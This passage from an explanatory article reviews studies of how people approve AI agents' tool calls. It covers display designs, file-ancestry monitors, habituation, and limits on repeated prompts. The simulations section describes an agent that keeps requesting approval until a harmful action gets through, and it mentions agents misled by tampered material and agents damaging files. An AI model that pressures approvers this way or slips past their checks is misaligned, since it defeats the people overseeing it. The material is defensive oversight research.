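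In the survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without careful checking, including destructive commands and reads of secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff may help by giving people something concrete to check, but the people who read diffs may also just be more careful. The survey relies on developers' own accounts and can't separate these explanations.

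People also approve prompts quickly for reasons other than habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver. Some prompts also omit information people need to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. People tend to report failures and not successes, so these counts don't show how often either problem leads to damage.

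### A study that varied the display

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a test of four approval displays. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing. Half the requests were harmless, and half violated a restriction the user had set.

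Each display built on the one before:

1. A conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
2. The second display added the exact arguments.
3. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, in order of time.
4. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but stated the combined consequence in one sentence and linked it to the relevant steps.

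| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, where a higher number means a more demanding task. Participants also answered questions about what they had seen more accurately, with 57.1% correct for the short description and 81.7% for the linked consequence.

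The participants evidently read the displays, at least during a 20-minute session. They approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the last display as with the first. They also refused more harmless requests, but that increase was much smaller than the drop in unsafe approvals, so they weren't just refusing everything.

#### How much weight the numbers can bear

The effects of the individual steps are uncertain. Showing exact arguments, which most display rules address, came with a drop of 11.7 points in unsafe approvals. A rough calculation that treats all 120 unsafe requests per display as independent puts the margin of error at about 13 points either way, so this drop could be chance. The real margin is probably wider, because each person made six of those decisions. The drop from the first display to the last was 30.8 points, with a margin of about 12 points by the same method,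 and it would exceed even a much wider margin.

Hossain and colleagues analyzed the last step more carefully because it isolates the effect of organizing the same facts differently. After adjustment, linked consequences reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, which includes no effect. The study had 120 unsafe requests per display. It would have needed roughly 450 for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 32.5% to 24.2%, even if every decision were independent.

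The researchers also didn't preregister their analysis, which would have meant publishing a plan for it before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards, and they describe their results as exploratory. The third display adds both the user's restriction and the log, so we can't tell which one helped. A study that tested them separately would be useful, because restating the restriction takes one line while the log takes many.

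The study differs most from real use in that half of its requests were unsafe. If only 5 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, those shown the short description would approve about three of the five unsafe requests and refuse 83 harmless ones. Those shown linked consequences would approve only about one unsafe request, but they would refuse 141 harmless ones and spend about nine hours deciding instead of four and a half. In practice, people who almost never meet an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests, both harmless and unsafe, and habituation could remove much of the benefit. Hossain and colleagues recommend that later studies vary how common violations are.

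### When earlier steps make a call forbidden

Two-thirds of the unsafe requests in the study were cumulative violations like the invoice case, in which the user allowed only summary totals but `report.csv` held the raw rows. The exact arguments would have been the same if the file had held only totals, so the second display couldn't have revealed most of the violations. The study may therefore understate how much showing exact arguments helps when the danger is visible in the call.

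A chronological log shows that the agent selected the raw rows and later wrote them to the file, but in separate entries. The approver has to notice both, connect them with the pending email, and remember the restriction. The fourth display states that the attachment contains material built from raw rows and that the call would send it to the auditor, so the approver doesn't have to connect the log entries. The approver still has to judge whether the call violates the restriction.

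To produce such a statement, a monitor tracks each file's ancestry. If the agent writes a file *z* from the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor records at least

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

where *L* is the set of everything a file may derive from. The rule is cautious, because it keeps an input in the ancestry even if nothing from it ended up in the file. Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, since honest totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor therefore also has to check how the agent derived the file.

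With linked consequences, participants approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 of 80 with the log. For the hardest kind, which depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either display. A single sentence may be too short to explain a chain of several files.

Participants always saw correct statements. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations, which are visible in the call itself, but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Nobody has tested whether approvers would notice a wrong or missing consequence. They might well miss it, because a clear sentence just above the buttons makes it easy to skip the log.

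### Other studies of people overseeing agents

People without a software background can catch a fair number of unwanted actions when the prompt uses plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words and included the data, recipient or amount.

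Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Their decisions depended on the action: 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the two aren't directly comparable because Yan's sessions were short, unwanted actions were common, and some were so mild that allowing them was hardly a mistake. Still, the contrast suggests that people pay more attention when they understand a request and care about its subject, as they seem to with Claude Code's plans.

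Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but it blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached a prompt, compared with 40.3% in the group that was prompted for every action.

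Part of that gap may exist because people who wrote "never" rules didn't see prompts for the actions they would have refused. But the group also did worse overall, even counting those automatic refusals. Having fewer prompts didn't make them more careful, perhaps because writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

Interrupting people can help if they have an easy way to check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that were working from tampered material or tools. With a static notice, 8.6% noticed a problem. The figure was 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work.

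The alert helped most when checking was easy. The share of people who noticed the problem rose from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task, where checking took more effort. These were general warnings, not displays of a call's arguments, but the result supports decoding values and resolving paths for the approver, since both make checking easier. Li and colleagues also found that many people who missed the problem trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

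A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old design. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy better with each richer display. The two studies used different tasks, and 12 participants are too few to settle the question.

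Reviewers' activity and confidence are both poor guides to whether they will catch a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected a coding agent's output, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Recording whether someone opened a prompt's details or scrolled to the end therefore doesn't show that they checked the right thing.

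### Simulations of repeated prompts

Kodathala and colleagues simulated how the number of prompts might affect an approver. Their results include no human data and depend on the assumption that each prompt in a ten-task session makes the next approval more likely.

| When the client asks | Simulated attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| About every call | 35% |
| About amounts and new payees only | 31% |

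With selective prompts, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from calls that ran without a prompt, and the other 6 came from calls that the approver saw and allowed. The tired approver did much better with fewer prompts, but skipping the prompt for some harmful calls erased most of that gain. Under other assumptions about fatigue, the policies rank differently.

When the same researchers tested an agent that keeps asking for approval, the harmful action always went through eventually if prompts were not limited. Limits such as one open prompt per session and a lockout after three refusals reduced this to 45 to 60% of the time.

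Limiting the number of requests helps only so much. In a simple model where an approver wrongly allows each request with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2, that is 89% for ten requests and still 49% for three. If a better display lowered *p* to 0.05, the chance for three requests would fall to 14%. The model assumes that *p* stays constant, but real approvers might become suspicious after the first refusal or give in out of annoyance.

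### When to ask and how much to show

A detailed display is practical only if prompts are rare. People took 33 seconds per decision with linked consequences. At that rate, 60 prompts a day would take more than half an hour, and few people would keep that up, while six would take just over three minutes. Designers who want people to read prompts should therefore reduce the number of prompts before shortening them.

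Prompts are easiest to remove when the user can undo the change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch as one diff, so that people can judge related changes together. This suits edits in a separate copy of a project, but a review at the end comes too late for a sent email or a payment. Even so, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the usual practice in the agents it examined.

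The client can also settle some calls without asking. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block violations and unclear cases automatically, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 test runs with one agent. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. People could then focus on the cases the monitor couldn't classify, with a note of what evidence was missing. A "never" rule is safer than an "ask" rule for actions a user would never want, because Yan's participants often approved actions they had chosen to be asked about.

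The remaining prompts should cover calls that are hard to reverse, send data or money to a new place, or go beyond what the user clearly requested. Developers say they want roughly this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. But these preferences don't prove that people decide well at those points. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them. When the agent asks may therefore matter more than anything the prompt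 displays.

For calls that still need a person's approval, the evidence favors showing more than a short description. The prompt should always show the exact arguments. Including the user's restriction takes one line and gives the approver something to compare the call with. A consequence statement is worth adding when the call depends on earlier steps, provided it links to those steps and identifies any gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can recover from the action. The client can work this out for a file under version control, but often not for a call to someone else's server.

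None of these studies followed people for weeks with the same prompt, so it is unknown how long the benefit of a better display lasts. A company could find out by occasionally showing its staff a test prompt for an unsafe call that can't run, and comparing how often they refuse it across displays and over time. It should also count how many harmless calls they refuse, because otherwise a prompt alarming enough to make everyone refuse every call would appear to be the best.
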